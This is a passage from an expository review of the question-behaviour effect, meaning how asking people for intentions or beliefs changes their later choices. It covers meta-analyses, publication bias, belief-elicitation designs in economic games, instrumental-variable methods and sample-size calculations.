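Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) found a similar effect on purchases in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*. According to Levav and Fitzsimons's (2006) summary in *When Questions Change Behavior*, the study covered more than 40,000 people, and a single question about buying a car raised purchases over the next six months by more than 35%. This is a relative increase, so if 2% of people would have bought a car anyway, the question would add about seven buyers for every thousand people asked.

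Asking repeatedly, by contrast, made people who had little intention of buying less and less likely to buy. A question about buying may therefore strengthen whichever way a person already leans. Both effects were smaller among people who had experience with the product.

### The average of 116 tests

Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests from 35 articles. The average effect was *d* = 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.30), where *d* is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. For something that people either do or don't do, a common conversion is

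odds ratio = e^(π*d*/√3),

which gives 1.55 here. If half of people would do something without the question, about 61% would do it after predicting their own behaviour. If 20% would do it without the question, the figure rises to 28%. On the same scale, Sherman's charity result is about 1.3 and the voting result about 0.75, so these early demonstrations were several times larger than the later average.

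The effect averaged 0.29 for healthy behaviours and 0.19 for helpful ones such as giving blood, but −0.05 for risky or undesirable ones, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was medium for the easiest behaviours and small for all others. It was also larger for students (0.31) than for other people (0.12).

Effects were also larger in the laboratory (0.38) than outside it (0.17). But 91% of the laboratory studies measured the behaviour immediately, compared with 4% of the field studies, so the shorter delay may matter more than the setting. When Wood and colleagues analysed all the promising explanations together, only how desirable the behaviour was, how difficult it was and whether the participants were students still predicted the size of the effect.

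The form of the question may also matter. Asking people to predict what they would do had an average effect of 0.29, compared with 0.12 for asking what they intended to do. This may be because a prediction feels more binding than an intention. But all the studies that asked only about intentions took place in the field, and most had long delays, which could also explain the smaller effect.

### Why would the question change behaviour?

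Wood and colleagues tested four explanations by checking whether the effect was larger in the studies where each one predicts it should be.

| Explanation | What happens in the person's mind | What the researchers compared across studies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude accessibility | Her attitude comes to mind more easily, so she acts on it | How favourable attitudes probably were, combined with the share of people who answered | A weak link, which disappeared after adjusting for other differences |
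| Cognitive dissonance | She notices that she has fallen short of her standards and acts better to relieve the discomfort | How uncomfortable people would probably feel if their actions and predictions didn't match | No detectable link |
| Simulation | She imagines the action, and an action that is easy to imagine seems more likely | How well the wording fitted people's probable attitudes | Smaller effects with a better fit, the opposite of the prediction |
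| Processing fluency | Having thought about the action once, she finds it easier to decide on it later | How closely the question matched the behaviour in action, target, context and time | No detectable link |

These results are weak evidence both for and against all four explanations. The researchers didn't measure what participants felt or imagined. They mostly rated what a typical participant would probably have felt, and two raters agreed only moderately on some ratings. If every study caused a similar amount of discomfort, dissonance could produce the whole effect without explaining any of the differences between studies.

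Wood and colleagues measured attitude accessibility by standardising the attitude rating and the response rate, then multiplying them. This creates another problem, because two below-average scores give a positive product, just as two above-average scores do, but the explanation predicts a large effect only when both scores are above average.

Experiments that vary the question are more informative. In *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, Morwitz and Fitzsimons (2004) gave 285 American students information about five unfamiliar Canadian chocolate bars and later let them choose one to keep. Some students were asked, at different points in the experiment, to rate how likely they would be to try "a Canadian candy bar". This question made students more likely to choose a bar they already had a favourable attitude towards, if that attitude came easily to mind, and less likely to choose one they had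 an unfavourable attitude towards. How easily an attitude came to mind can explain which bar students took, but a wish to keep their word can't, since the question named no brand.

Levav and Fitzsimons varied the wording of the question. They asked 99 students about their eating habits and, an hour later, offered them rice cakes or chocolate-chip cookies. Of the students asked about orange drinks, 92% chose the cookies, compared with 65% of those who had rated how likely they were to eat fatty food in the coming week and 38% of those who had rated how likely they were to avoid it. Levav and Fitzsimons argue that people who disapprove of fatty food find it easy to picture themselves avoiding it. But saying that you will avoid something also sounds like a resolution, so commitment would explain the result equally well.

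Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, tried to strengthen dissonance directly. In their online experiment, which 1,534 people completed, one group answered questions about six health behaviours, a second read a message about the importance of healthy living before answering the same questions, and a third answered questions about shopping. Four weeks later, the group that answered only the health questions reported about 0.12 standard deviations more healthy behaviour than the shopping group (p = 0.07). The group that also read the message reported about 0.26 standard deviations more than the shopping group (p < 0.001).

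Wilding and colleagues take this as support for the dissonance explanation. But the message also urged people to "Make the healthy choice!" and told them how much disease they could prevent. Nobody read the message without answering the health questions, so we can't rule out that it worked as ordinary health advice. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and those who had just read that healthy living matters may have been keener to look healthy.

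### Why do other reviewers find a smaller effect?

Rodrigues, O'Brien and colleagues (2015), in *The question–behavior effect*, reviewed 41 randomised studies of health behaviour and pooled 33 of them. The average effect was 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.13), less than half of Wood and colleagues' estimate. Wood and colleagues had called the effect potentially "hugely valuable" for social policy and public health. In a commentary on the larger estimate, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) concluded that the case for using the effect in public health is "currently limited".

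The reviews pooled different studies. Wood and colleagues covered all kinds of behaviour and included studies without random assignment. They counted only questions about intentions or predictions, whereas Rodrigues and colleagues included surveys about past behaviour, such as how much people drank. Ten of their 41 studies measured drinking, and Wood and colleagues also found no effect on risky behaviours.

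The reviewers also classified some behaviours differently. Wood and colleagues counted blood donation as helping others, while Rodrigues and colleagues counted it as a health behaviour. When the commentary sorted its own studies in roughly the same way as Wood and colleagues, it found an effect of 0.14 for health, 0.05 for helping and almost zero for risky behaviours. The pattern was the same as theirs, but the effects were still much smaller.

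Publication bias probably inflates both averages. Researchers often test the effect as a small part of a larger trial, and may not report it if they find nothing. Wood and colleagues included only published studies that used one of the effect's names, and researchers who find no effect have less reason to mention it by name. Wood and colleagues' average fell from 0.24 to 0.15 when they added 18 hypothetical results to stand in for studies that seemed to be missing. Rodrigues and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. Only one of the 41 studies they reviewed was preregistered, and it found no effect.

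Self-reported outcomes are another possible source of error, and 29 of the 41 studies relied on them. Someone who has predicted that she will floss may later exaggerate how often she did. But this doesn't seem to explain the average effect. In Wood and colleagues' data, the average effect was 0.25 for behaviour that researchers observed or took from records, and 0.19 for self-reported behaviour.

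Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, added ten newer trials to the 33 that the earlier review had pooled. Several of the newer trials were very large. In one, almost 40,000 people in Scotland received a letter about bowel cancer screening, and about half of them also received a questionnaire. Another measured whether more than 4,600 people registered as organ donors. Neither trial found that the questions helped.

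| Evidence | Average effect (*d*) | Share who would act after the question, if 50% would without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, 116 tests | 0.24 | 61% |
| The same tests, adjusted for missing studies | 0.15 | 57% |
| Rodrigues and colleagues, 33 trials | 0.09 | 54% |
| Miles and colleagues, all 43 trials | 0.06 | 53% |
| 37 of these trials, not preregistered | 0.09 | 54% |
| 6 of these trials, preregistered | −0.02 | 49% |

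The six preregistered trials had about 59,000 participants in total, and their 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.04. The gap between their results and those of the other 37 trials is too large to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.003). Publication bias is an obvious explanation, because a researcher who has registered a trial can't easily hide a null result. Miles and colleagues accept that this bias might account for the whole effect. They still lean towards a small real effect, partly because the estimate remained at 0.07 in the trials with the soundest methods.

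The preregistered trials differ from Sherman's studies in other ways too. The five newer ones used longer surveys instead of a single prediction, and some concerned drinking or sexual behaviour, for which earlier research had also shown little sign of an effect. The screening and organ donation trials also asked people how much they would regret not acting. In Wood and colleagues' data, studies with questions about regret had an average effect of only 0.08, perhaps because people felt manipulated. The length of the survey may also have put people off. *Theory Content, Question-Behavior Effects, or Form of Delivery Effects*, which reports two further organ donation trials, gives this as a possible reason for the lower donation rates in the earlier trial's questionnaire groups.

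Many people also ignore questionnaires that arrive by post. If only half the recipients answer, an effect of 0.10 on those who do will average 0.05 across the whole group. This could hide a small benefit, but Wood and colleagues found no sign that field studies with higher response rates had larger effects. The preregistered trials are therefore strong evidence that posting a long questionnaire does little for public health, but weaker evidence about the effect of a single prediction that someone makes in a laboratory minutes before acting.

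Even a large effect wouldn't settle whether such questions are useful in practice. Rodrigues and colleagues want to know whether a questionnaire works better than a plain reminder, but studies usually compare asking a question only with not asking one. Even a small effect can cause problems for researchers. If a trial asks everyone about their drinking at the start, people in both groups may drink less, which leaves less drinking for the treatment to reduce. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* includes the question–behaviour effect among the most compelling evidence that measuring people can change them.

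### Predicting oneself and predicting a stranger

Wood and colleagues left out experiments in which people predicted someone else's behaviour, so their average is not direct evidence about belief questions in games. Levav and Fitzsimons compared predictions about oneself with predictions about someone else in an experiment with 145 business students. Some rated how likely they were to floss in the next two weeks, some rated how likely a classmate was to do so, and the rest answered a question about reading for pleasure.

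| Question about | Number of students | Times they reported flossing in the next two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Their own flossing | 51 | 6.25 |
| A classmate's flossing | 48 | 4.23 |
| Their own reading | 46 | 4.11 |

Students who predicted their own flossing differed from each of the other groups, with p-values just below 0.05. Predicting a classmate's flossing seemed to make no difference, but the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 fewer times to 1.9 more, so the experiment is too small to rule out an effect nearly as large as that of predicting one's own.

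Levav and Fitzsimons attribute the result to how easily people can imagine the behaviour. In a follow-up survey, people rated the ease of imagining themselves flossing at an average of 8.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the ease of imagining a classmate flossing at 5.6. The researchers admit that people may also care more when a prediction is about themselves.

Commitment is another explanation. Someone who says that she will floss has set herself a standard. Saying that a classmate will floss commits her to nothing, and flossing herself won't make that prediction more accurate. Payment for accuracy would widen this difference, because only someone who predicts her own choice can earn the bonus by changing that choice.

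The evidence that self-predictions work as commitments is mixed. Commitment should be stronger when people answer a person instead of a form, but Wood and colleagues found almost the same effect with personal contact (0.22) as without it (0.24). However, only 12 tests involved personal contact. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2016), in *The question-behaviour effect*, found larger effects when people answered questions face to face.

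Commitment also won't necessarily improve behaviour, because people may commit to only a little. In Falk and Zimmermann's donation experiment, people named low amounts and then gave less than people who hadn't named an amount. By contrast, most of the behaviours in Wood and colleagues' review were things people like to say they will do.

Other parts of this research could apply to forecasts about strangers. A question about how many people donate may make the forecaster think about donating and her own attitude to it, even though she has not committed herself to anything. Effects were larger in studies with student participants, a laboratory setting and a short delay, which are also typical of economic games. A null result from a postal survey is therefore weak evidence that asking students for their beliefs just before they choose has no effect.

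Forecasts about others also matter more in games than in the flossing experiment, because a partner's choice can change what a player earns or considers fair, while a classmate's flossing has no bearing on whether a student should floss. The fall in cooperation in Croson's prisoner's dilemma corresponds to a *d* of about 0.57, more than twice the average effect of predicting one's own behaviour. A commitment or reminder to behave well can't explain a fall in cooperation. Unless the fall was mainly due to chance, it probably came from what the question made players think about their partner or the payoffs.

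A conditional cooperator's forecast of what others will give may come close to a self-prediction, because by her own rule what she ought to give depends on what they give. So if commitment plays a part in public goods games, asking players for their beliefs should pull conditional cooperators' contributions towards those beliefs and leave selfish players' contributions unchanged.

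## How can an experimenter separate the effect of the question from the behaviour?

The best time to ask for a belief depends on what the researcher wants to learn. The aim may be to find out how people behave when nobody asks about their beliefs, what they expect, or how much a change in expectations would change their choices. A design that suits one of these aims often makes another harder to achieve.

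| What the researcher wants | Who states a belief, and when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour | Nobody, or the players as a surprise afterwards | No beliefs, or beliefs that the choice may have shaped |
| Natural behaviour and average beliefs | Separate participants | No link between one player's belief and her own choice |
| Beliefs that no choice has shaped | The players, before they choose | The later choice may change |
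| The effect of beliefs on choices | Players whose beliefs the experimenter shifts at random, plus a group that states none | Large samples, and assumptions about how the shift works |

### Leaving the choice alone

An experimenter can leave the question out of the main study and ask other people instead. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, did this because they feared that belief questions would contaminate their results. Their 256 participants played in groups of four. In each period, every member either paid a fixed stake or paid nothing, and those who paid got double the stake back only if all four had paid. A selfish player who doesn't mind risk should therefore pay if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other three will all pay. In the final period, 61% of the groups that started with a stake of 2 points and raised it gradually to 14 succeeded, compared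 with 17% of those that started at 14.

Ye and colleagues suspected that small early stakes made people more confident in each other. To test this, they ran the game again with 24 new participants and asked for their beliefs in every period. Those certain the other three would pay were 92 percentage points more likely to pay than those certain they wouldn't. The difference was 52 points after adjusting for the person, the period, and earlier choices and results.

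The main experiment included no belief questions, so the link between beliefs and choices comes only from people who answered such questions separately. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the stated beliefs may be after-the-fact rationalisations. The 480 observations also come from just 24 people, who influenced each other's play.

The experimenter can also ask separate participants, who don't play, to forecast the players' choices. These forecasters have no choices of their own to justify, but they may expect something different from what the players expect. Their forecasts may help to explain why people behave differently in two versions of a game. But because the forecasts can't show which players were optimistic, they don't help to explain why two players behave differently in the same version.

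Another option is to ask the players themselves at the end. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes a lie-detection experiment in which participants could switch from their own guess to an AI advisor's. The researchers suspected that asking how good the advisor was would affect switching, so they put the question in the exit questionnaire. By then, participants had dealt with the advisor and might have changed their minds about it. The researchers therefore ran a second version that asked before the task, and compared the beliefs stated in the two versions. Testing whether the early question affected switching would require comparing how often people switched in each version.

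A delay between the question and the choice may also help. Cantoni and colleagues asked students a week before a Hong Kong protest what they expected others to do. Canen and Chakraborty (2022) re-examine that study in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*. A week gives people time to forget what they said, but they may also change their minds or drop out. An experimenter who needs 350 people at the end and expects to lose 30% has to start with 500.

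Asking a question may still affect the choice after a delay. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that some effects of earlier questions last for weeks. It also describes a study in which Sheagley and Clifford asked some people background questions just before an experiment and others in an earlier survey. The results were similar for both groups. The questions may have had little effect at either time, or their effect may have outlasted the delay. To tell which, an experimenter would need a group that wasn't asked the questions.

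In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* (2019), Alempaki, Colman and colleagues had 94 people play eight two-player games without being asked for their beliefs. Another 100 people from the same student population first ranked the possible payoffs in each game and estimated how many of ten opponents would choose each action. Their answers stayed on the screen while they chose. Overall, the two groups made similar choices. But the second group always did both tasks, and ranking payoffs and stating beliefs could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. A third group that only stated beliefs would have separated these effects.

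People who did these tasks chose the best response to their stated beliefs 54% of the time, or 57% when Alempaki and colleagues used the payoff rankings instead of the money amounts. Random choice among three actions would give 33%. If people had a strong urge to fit their choices to their stated beliefs, we would expect a higher rate with those beliefs in front of them. However, people can act on that urge only if they can work out which choice fits.

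### Getting beliefs that no choice has shaped

Asking for beliefs before the choice rules out ex-post rationalisation, provided the player hasn't already made up her mind. It also avoids the problem of deciding whom to ask about, because that decision matters mainly when people have a choice to justify. The question may change what people do next, but a researcher who needs only beliefs can accept that.

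But even when no choice has shaped a person's belief, a researcher can misinterpret their answer. People usually think several outcomes are possible, and how they are paid determines which single number they should report. Suppose a student thinks that turnout at a protest will be 10% with probability 0.4, 20% with probability 0.3 and 60% with probability 0.3.

| Payment for the guess | Most profitable report |
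|---|---|
| A bonus for a guess very close to the truth | 10%, the most likely value |
| A payment that falls in proportion to the error | 20%, the median |
| A payment that falls with the square of the error | 28%, the average |

This can reverse a conclusion. Cantoni and colleagues paid students 10 Hong Kong dollars for guessing others' participation in a protest to within 2 percentage points. Students who raised their stated beliefs about participation became less likely to protest. Cantoni and colleagues concluded that this contradicts models in which people always become keener to protest when they expect others to join.

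Canen and Chakraborty point out that the bonus rewarded students for reporting the most likely value. In their example, a student thinks the most likely value is 14%, but her average expectation is 27%. When she learns that the figure is 17%, her most likely value rises and her average falls. If she then stays at home, she seems to be leaving protesting to others if we go by her stated belief, but following the crowd if we go by her average expectation. They estimate that the two measures would have moved in opposite directions for over a third of the students. Their argument doesn't prove the original conclusion wrong, because the average and the most likely value may have been the same for some students.

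### An example with four groups

Suppose an experimenter randomly divides 1,200 people into four equal groups, and each person plays a prisoner's dilemma once. One group never states a belief. The other three say how likely they think their partner is to cooperate, but aren't paid for their answers. If the experimenter paid for beliefs, paying for either the game or the belief question at random would protect the incentives, because the question meets Pęski and Stewart's condition. The results below are invented.

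| Group | Cooperated | Average stated chance that the partner cooperates | Gap in stated belief between cooperators and defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 60% | – | – |
| Question before the choice | 48% | 50% | 30 points |
| Question on the same screen | 52% | 52% | 40 points |
| Surprise question after the choice | 60% | 54% | 35 points |

Comparing the "before" group with the "no question" group gives the total effect of asking first, a fall in cooperation of 12 percentage points. Random assignment justifies the comparison, but we can't tell from it whether deliberation, choice alignment or a reminder of a norm caused the fall.

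Comparing the "same screen" group with the "no question" group gives the effect of asking alongside the choice, a fall of 8 points. An experimenter who had only the "before" and "same screen" groups would see a difference of 4 points and might conclude that the question hardly matters. But everyone in those two groups answered the question, so the difference measures only the effect of asking earlier and leaves out most of the fall.

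The "surprise" and "no question" groups should cooperate equally often, apart from chance differences, because neither group knows about a belief question when choosing. A clear difference would suggest that people in the "surprise" group had found out about the question beforehand or that the experimenter had treated the groups differently. If the instructions are identical up to the choice, she can combine the two groups and compare the "before" group with 600 people instead of 300.

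The beliefs are harder to interpret. The average is 4 points higher in the surprise group than in the "before" group, although latent beliefs could be the same. Suppose they average 50% in both groups. After choosing, the cooperators in the surprise group raise their reports by 10 points to justify their choice, and the defectors lower theirs by 5. With 60% cooperators, the average report rises by

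0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points.

The consensus effect could produce the same shift, and a difference in latent beliefs could too, if answering before the choice makes people more pessimistic than answering after it.

The gap between cooperators and defectors doesn't isolate one effect either. Choice alignment can widen it in the "before" group, ex-post rationalisation can widen it in the surprise group, and both may operate when people do everything on one screen. The experimenter therefore can't use the 5-point difference between "surprise" and "before" to measure how strong either effect is. To isolate alignment, the experimenter needs the random-shift test described earlier, in which the answer form raises or lowers stated beliefs without giving any information.

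### What random order can't reveal

An experimenter often wants to know whether a treatment affects optimists more than pessimists. To find out, she needs to know what each person believed before the treatment and how that person would have chosen without a belief question. She can't observe both, because once she has asked someone for a belief, she can no longer see what they would have chosen if she hadn't asked.

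Blackwell and colleagues examine this problem using a survey experiment in Kenya's Rift Valley. Horowitz and Klaus had tested whether a politician gains more support by talking about land rights, and whether this works better on people who feel their land is insecure. Asking people about their land before the speech could make them all think about the issue, including those who then hear a speech that doesn't mention it. If they are asked afterwards, the speech may have caused some of the insecurity they report. Horowitz and Klaus randomised whether the question came before or after the speech. The land rights speech appeared to gain 25 to 50 percentage points more support among people who felt their land was insecure than among others.

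Blackwell and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, even random order can't establish whether the true difference is positive or negative. The experimenter can learn how many people felt insecure before hearing the speech, but not how those particular people would have reacted if nobody had asked them.

Assumptions can narrow the range. If the early question can change people's support in only one direction, and for at most a share θ of any group, the true difference is within 2θ of the estimate from people who answered the question first. If that estimate is 30 points, the true difference is positive as long as the question changes support for fewer than 15% of any group. An experimenter can report this threshold and let readers judge whether the question plausibly affects fewer people than that.

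If a belief question lowers cooperation by 10 percentage points in both the treatment and control groups, the estimated effect of the treatment is still correct, although both cooperation rates are too low. The estimate is wrong when the question affects the two groups differently.

Researchers who study language models can ask for a belief and a choice in separate contexts, so that neither answer influences the other. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the same medical case twice, asking for a probability in one context and a decision in the other. An experimenter can't do this with one person, because they would remember the first question when answering the second.

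### Choices for every possible action of the others

To learn how people respond to what others do, an experimenter can ask for conditional choices instead of beliefs. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, each player fills in a 21-row table, stating how much she would contribute for each average contribution by the other three members of her group. So that any row could determine a real contribution, each player also states an ordinary contribution. A random draw then selects three members who give their ordinary contributions, while the fourth gives the amount in her table. If the three give 6, 10 and 14 tokens, the fourth contributes the amount she wrote in the row for 10.

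Some participants were conditional cooperators and some never gave anything, but the tables also showed that about 12% gave more as others gave more up to a point, and then gave less. A single choice from each participant would have hidden this pattern.

The table and a person's stated belief together predict her choice. Someone who wrote 7 in the row for 12 and later expects the others to give 12 should give 7. If she gives 10, she may have changed her choice to fit her belief, or reported a belief that fits her choice. She may also respond differently when she expects 12 but isn't certain of it than when the table states 12 as a fact.

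The table may itself change behaviour, because filling in 21 rows makes people think about the others at least as much as a belief question does. It may also suggest that how much they give should depend on what others give. Fischbacher and Gächter used the table before the ten rounds in three sessions and after them in the other three, and participants didn't know about the second task until they had finished the first. Comparing first-round contributions between the two orders would show whether the table changes behaviour, but not whether the belief question does, because everyone answered that question in the ten rounds.

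### Shifting beliefs with an instrument

Experimenters can estimate the effect of beliefs on choices more directly by changing the beliefs at random. Economists call the random change an instrument because they use it to isolate the part of a belief that is unrelated to the person's character.

*Beliefs and actions in the trust game* (Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker, 2014) did this with a game in which the first player sends money to a second player, who can send some back. A random process changed the amount that came back, and only the first player learned of the change. First players who learned of an increase had reason to expect more back, whether or not they were trusting people.

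Suppose, with invented numbers, that first players who hear good news expect to get back 50% of what the second player receives, and send €6. Those who hear bad news expect 30% and send €5. The instrumental estimate is the difference in choices divided by the difference in beliefs:

(6 − 5) ÷ (50 − 30) = €0.05 for each percentage point.

Comparing optimists with pessimists could give a larger figure, because generous people send more anyway and the consensus effect may lead them to expect more too. A random instrument avoids this problem because generous people are equally likely to hear good or bad news.

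Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that beliefs significantly affected how much people sent. In their 2012 working paper, they reported that this effect was only slightly smaller than the estimate without the instrument, and that the difference was not significant. They took this as consistent with a mild influence of social norms or other omitted factors. However, generosity tends to make the estimate without the instrument too large, while random errors in stated beliefs tend to make it too small. The two estimates could therefore be similar because these biases nearly cancel out.

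The method also requires the news to affect choices only by changing the return the first player expects. This could fail if she cares about why the money comes back. She might value €3 from a generous partner more than €3 partly determined by a random process, and so send less than she would if she cared only about the amount she expected back.

### Why the question still matters with an instrument

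If everyone answers the belief question, using a random instrument doesn't remove the question's influence. The instrument estimates the effect of beliefs among people who have just stated them, which may differ from the effect among people who haven't.

Suppose a conditional cooperator wants to give half of what she expects others to give. If good news raises her belief from 6 tokens to 12, she raises her gift from 3 to 6. Now suppose she states her belief accurately before choosing and feels some pull towards giving the amount she stated. If the pull is as strong as in the earlier model of alignment (*k* = 0.5), she gives two thirds of what she expects, so the same news raises her gift from 4 to 8.

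| | Rise in belief | Rise in gift | Effect per token of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief question | 6 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Belief question before the choice | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

An experimenter who asks everyone for their beliefs would estimate 0.67. Her estimate is correct for the people in her experiment but overstates how strongly beliefs guide choices elsewhere. Deliberation could have a similar effect by making people pay more attention to what others will do.

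To avoid this, the experimenter can give the same random news to two groups and ask only one of them for beliefs. She uses the group that answers to measure how far the news moves beliefs, and the other group to measure how far it moves choices. Dividing the change in choices, 3, by the change in beliefs, 6, gives the correct 0.50. She has to assume that the news moves beliefs equally in both groups, but she doesn't need a belief and a choice unaffected by the question from the same person. If she also records the choices of the group that answered, she can see whether the question made people respond more strongly to the news.

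### Asking before giving information

Surveys often use information as the instrument. The researcher asks for a prior belief, gives some people a fact or forecast, asks for their belief again and then measures a choice or a plan. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) distinguishes designs that give the control group no information from designs that give the two groups different information. Roth and Wohlfart (2020) used the second design, giving households either an optimistic or a pessimistic expert forecast of the risk of a recession.

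If the control group receives no information, it is hard to avoid asking for prior beliefs. Suppose half the treatment group thinks the risk of a recession is 10%, the other half thinks it is 50%, and all learn that experts say 30%. The first half revises upwards and the second downwards, so the average belief may not move. The researcher needs the prior beliefs to see that the information had an effect.

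Someone who has just typed an estimate of 10% may stick to it, as people in Falk and Zimmermann's experiment stuck to their first estimates of the number of peas in a bowl. This would make the information look less persuasive than it is. Roth and Wohlfart found that asking for priors had no significant effect on how much people learned from the forecast, which is encouraging for this kind of question.

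When a researcher asks everyone for a prior, both groups have thought about the subject, so the reminder alone can't explain a difference between them. But the result applies only to people who have had the reminder. The researcher can check whether this matters by leaving out the prior question for a random half of each group. This is easier when the groups receive different forecasts, because the optimistic forecast should leave people with lower estimates of the risk than the pessimistic one, whatever they believed before.

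Another problem is that people who revise their beliefs a lot count for more in the usual estimate. Suppose one half of a sample cares about the subject and already knows a good deal about it. The information moves their beliefs by 2 points, and each point changes their behaviour by 0.9 units. The other half knows little, so their beliefs move by 8 points, but each point changes their behaviour by only 0.3. The average effect of a one-point change is 0.6. The usual estimate is

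(2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.3) ÷ (2 + 8) = 0.42.

*Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) re-analysed six prominent studies, on subjects from the choice of a college major to expectations about the economy. In five, the average effect of beliefs on behaviour was larger than the usual estimate, and in two it was more than twice as large. Its explanation is that people put more effort into forming precise beliefs when those beliefs matter for their decisions. The belief question doesn't cause this bias, so leaving it out wouldn't help.

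### How many people does a comparison need?

For a choice between two actions, an experimenter can estimate how many people she needs in each of two equal groups as

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* and *q* are the true cooperation rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True cooperation rates | People needed per group |
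|---|---|
| 77.5% and 55% | about 65 |
| 60% and 48% | about 270 |
| 60% and 70% | about 350 |
| 48% and 52% | about 2,450 |

The first row has the rates from Croson's prisoner's dilemma. She had 40 people in each group, so even if the true difference was as large as the one she found, she had only about a 59% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test. With groups this small, a difference must be around 21 points to be significant. Small experiments that find a significant effect therefore tend to overestimate it, and anyone repeating one should plan for a smaller effect. If the question lowered cooperation from 77.5% by half as much as Croson found, a new experiment would need about 250 people in each group.

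In the four-group example, 300 people per group are enough to detect the 12-point effect of asking first, but far too few to detect the 4-point difference between "before" and "same screen". Differences between types of people are even harder to detect. Suppose half the participants are selfish, and the experimenter wants to know whether the question affects them 10 points more than it affects the others. She needs roughly 1,400 people per group, about four times as many as she would need to detect an overall effect of 10 points.

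These figures assume that people decide independently, but members of a group in a repeated game don't. If the choices of four people who play together have a correlation of 0.3, the experimenter needs 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many people.

### When is a question harmless?

A small experiment can easily miss a large effect, yet researchers often vary the order of the tasks, find no significant difference and conclude that the order didn't matter. In Alempaki and colleagues' study, about 50 people who did the extra tasks and about 47 who didn't played each role in each game. For a single role and game, the difference between the groups would have to be around 28 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Combining the games helps only if the tasks push choices in a consistent direction.

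In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is too large to ignore. Before collecting data, the experimenter decides what size counts as too large, say 5 points in either direction. She then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −5 and 5, she rejects the null hypothesis and treats the effect as negligible. If the true effect were 5 points or more, she would make this mistake at most 5% of the time.

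Suppose 60% cooperate without the question and 62% with it.

| People per group | 90% confidence interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9 to 13 points | No | No |
| 1,650 | −0.8 to 4.8 points | No | Yes |
| 6,000 | 0.5 to 3.5 points | Yes | Yes |

With 100 people in each group, the experimenter doesn't know whether the question matters, while with 6,000 she knows that it has a small effect. If the question has no effect, she needs about 1,650 people per group for an 80% chance of passing the test with a margin of 5 points, or about 410 with a margin of 10. In Aoyagi and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain end, the estimated effect was a rise of 2 points, which would pass with a margin of 10 but not 5.

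The margin should depend on what the experiment is for. A question that changes a treatment's effect by 2 points won't alter the conclusion if the treatment raises cooperation by 20 points, but it matters a great deal if the treatment raises it by only 3. Experimenters should choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough to pass.

Equal average contributions also don't show that the link between beliefs and choices is unaffected. Stating beliefs can lead people to align their choices with them, which can raise some people's contributions and lower others', leaving the average unchanged. A researcher who cares about this link should test it for equivalence. She can give randomly assigned news to people who state beliefs and people who don't, and check whether it changes both groups' choices by nearly the same amount.
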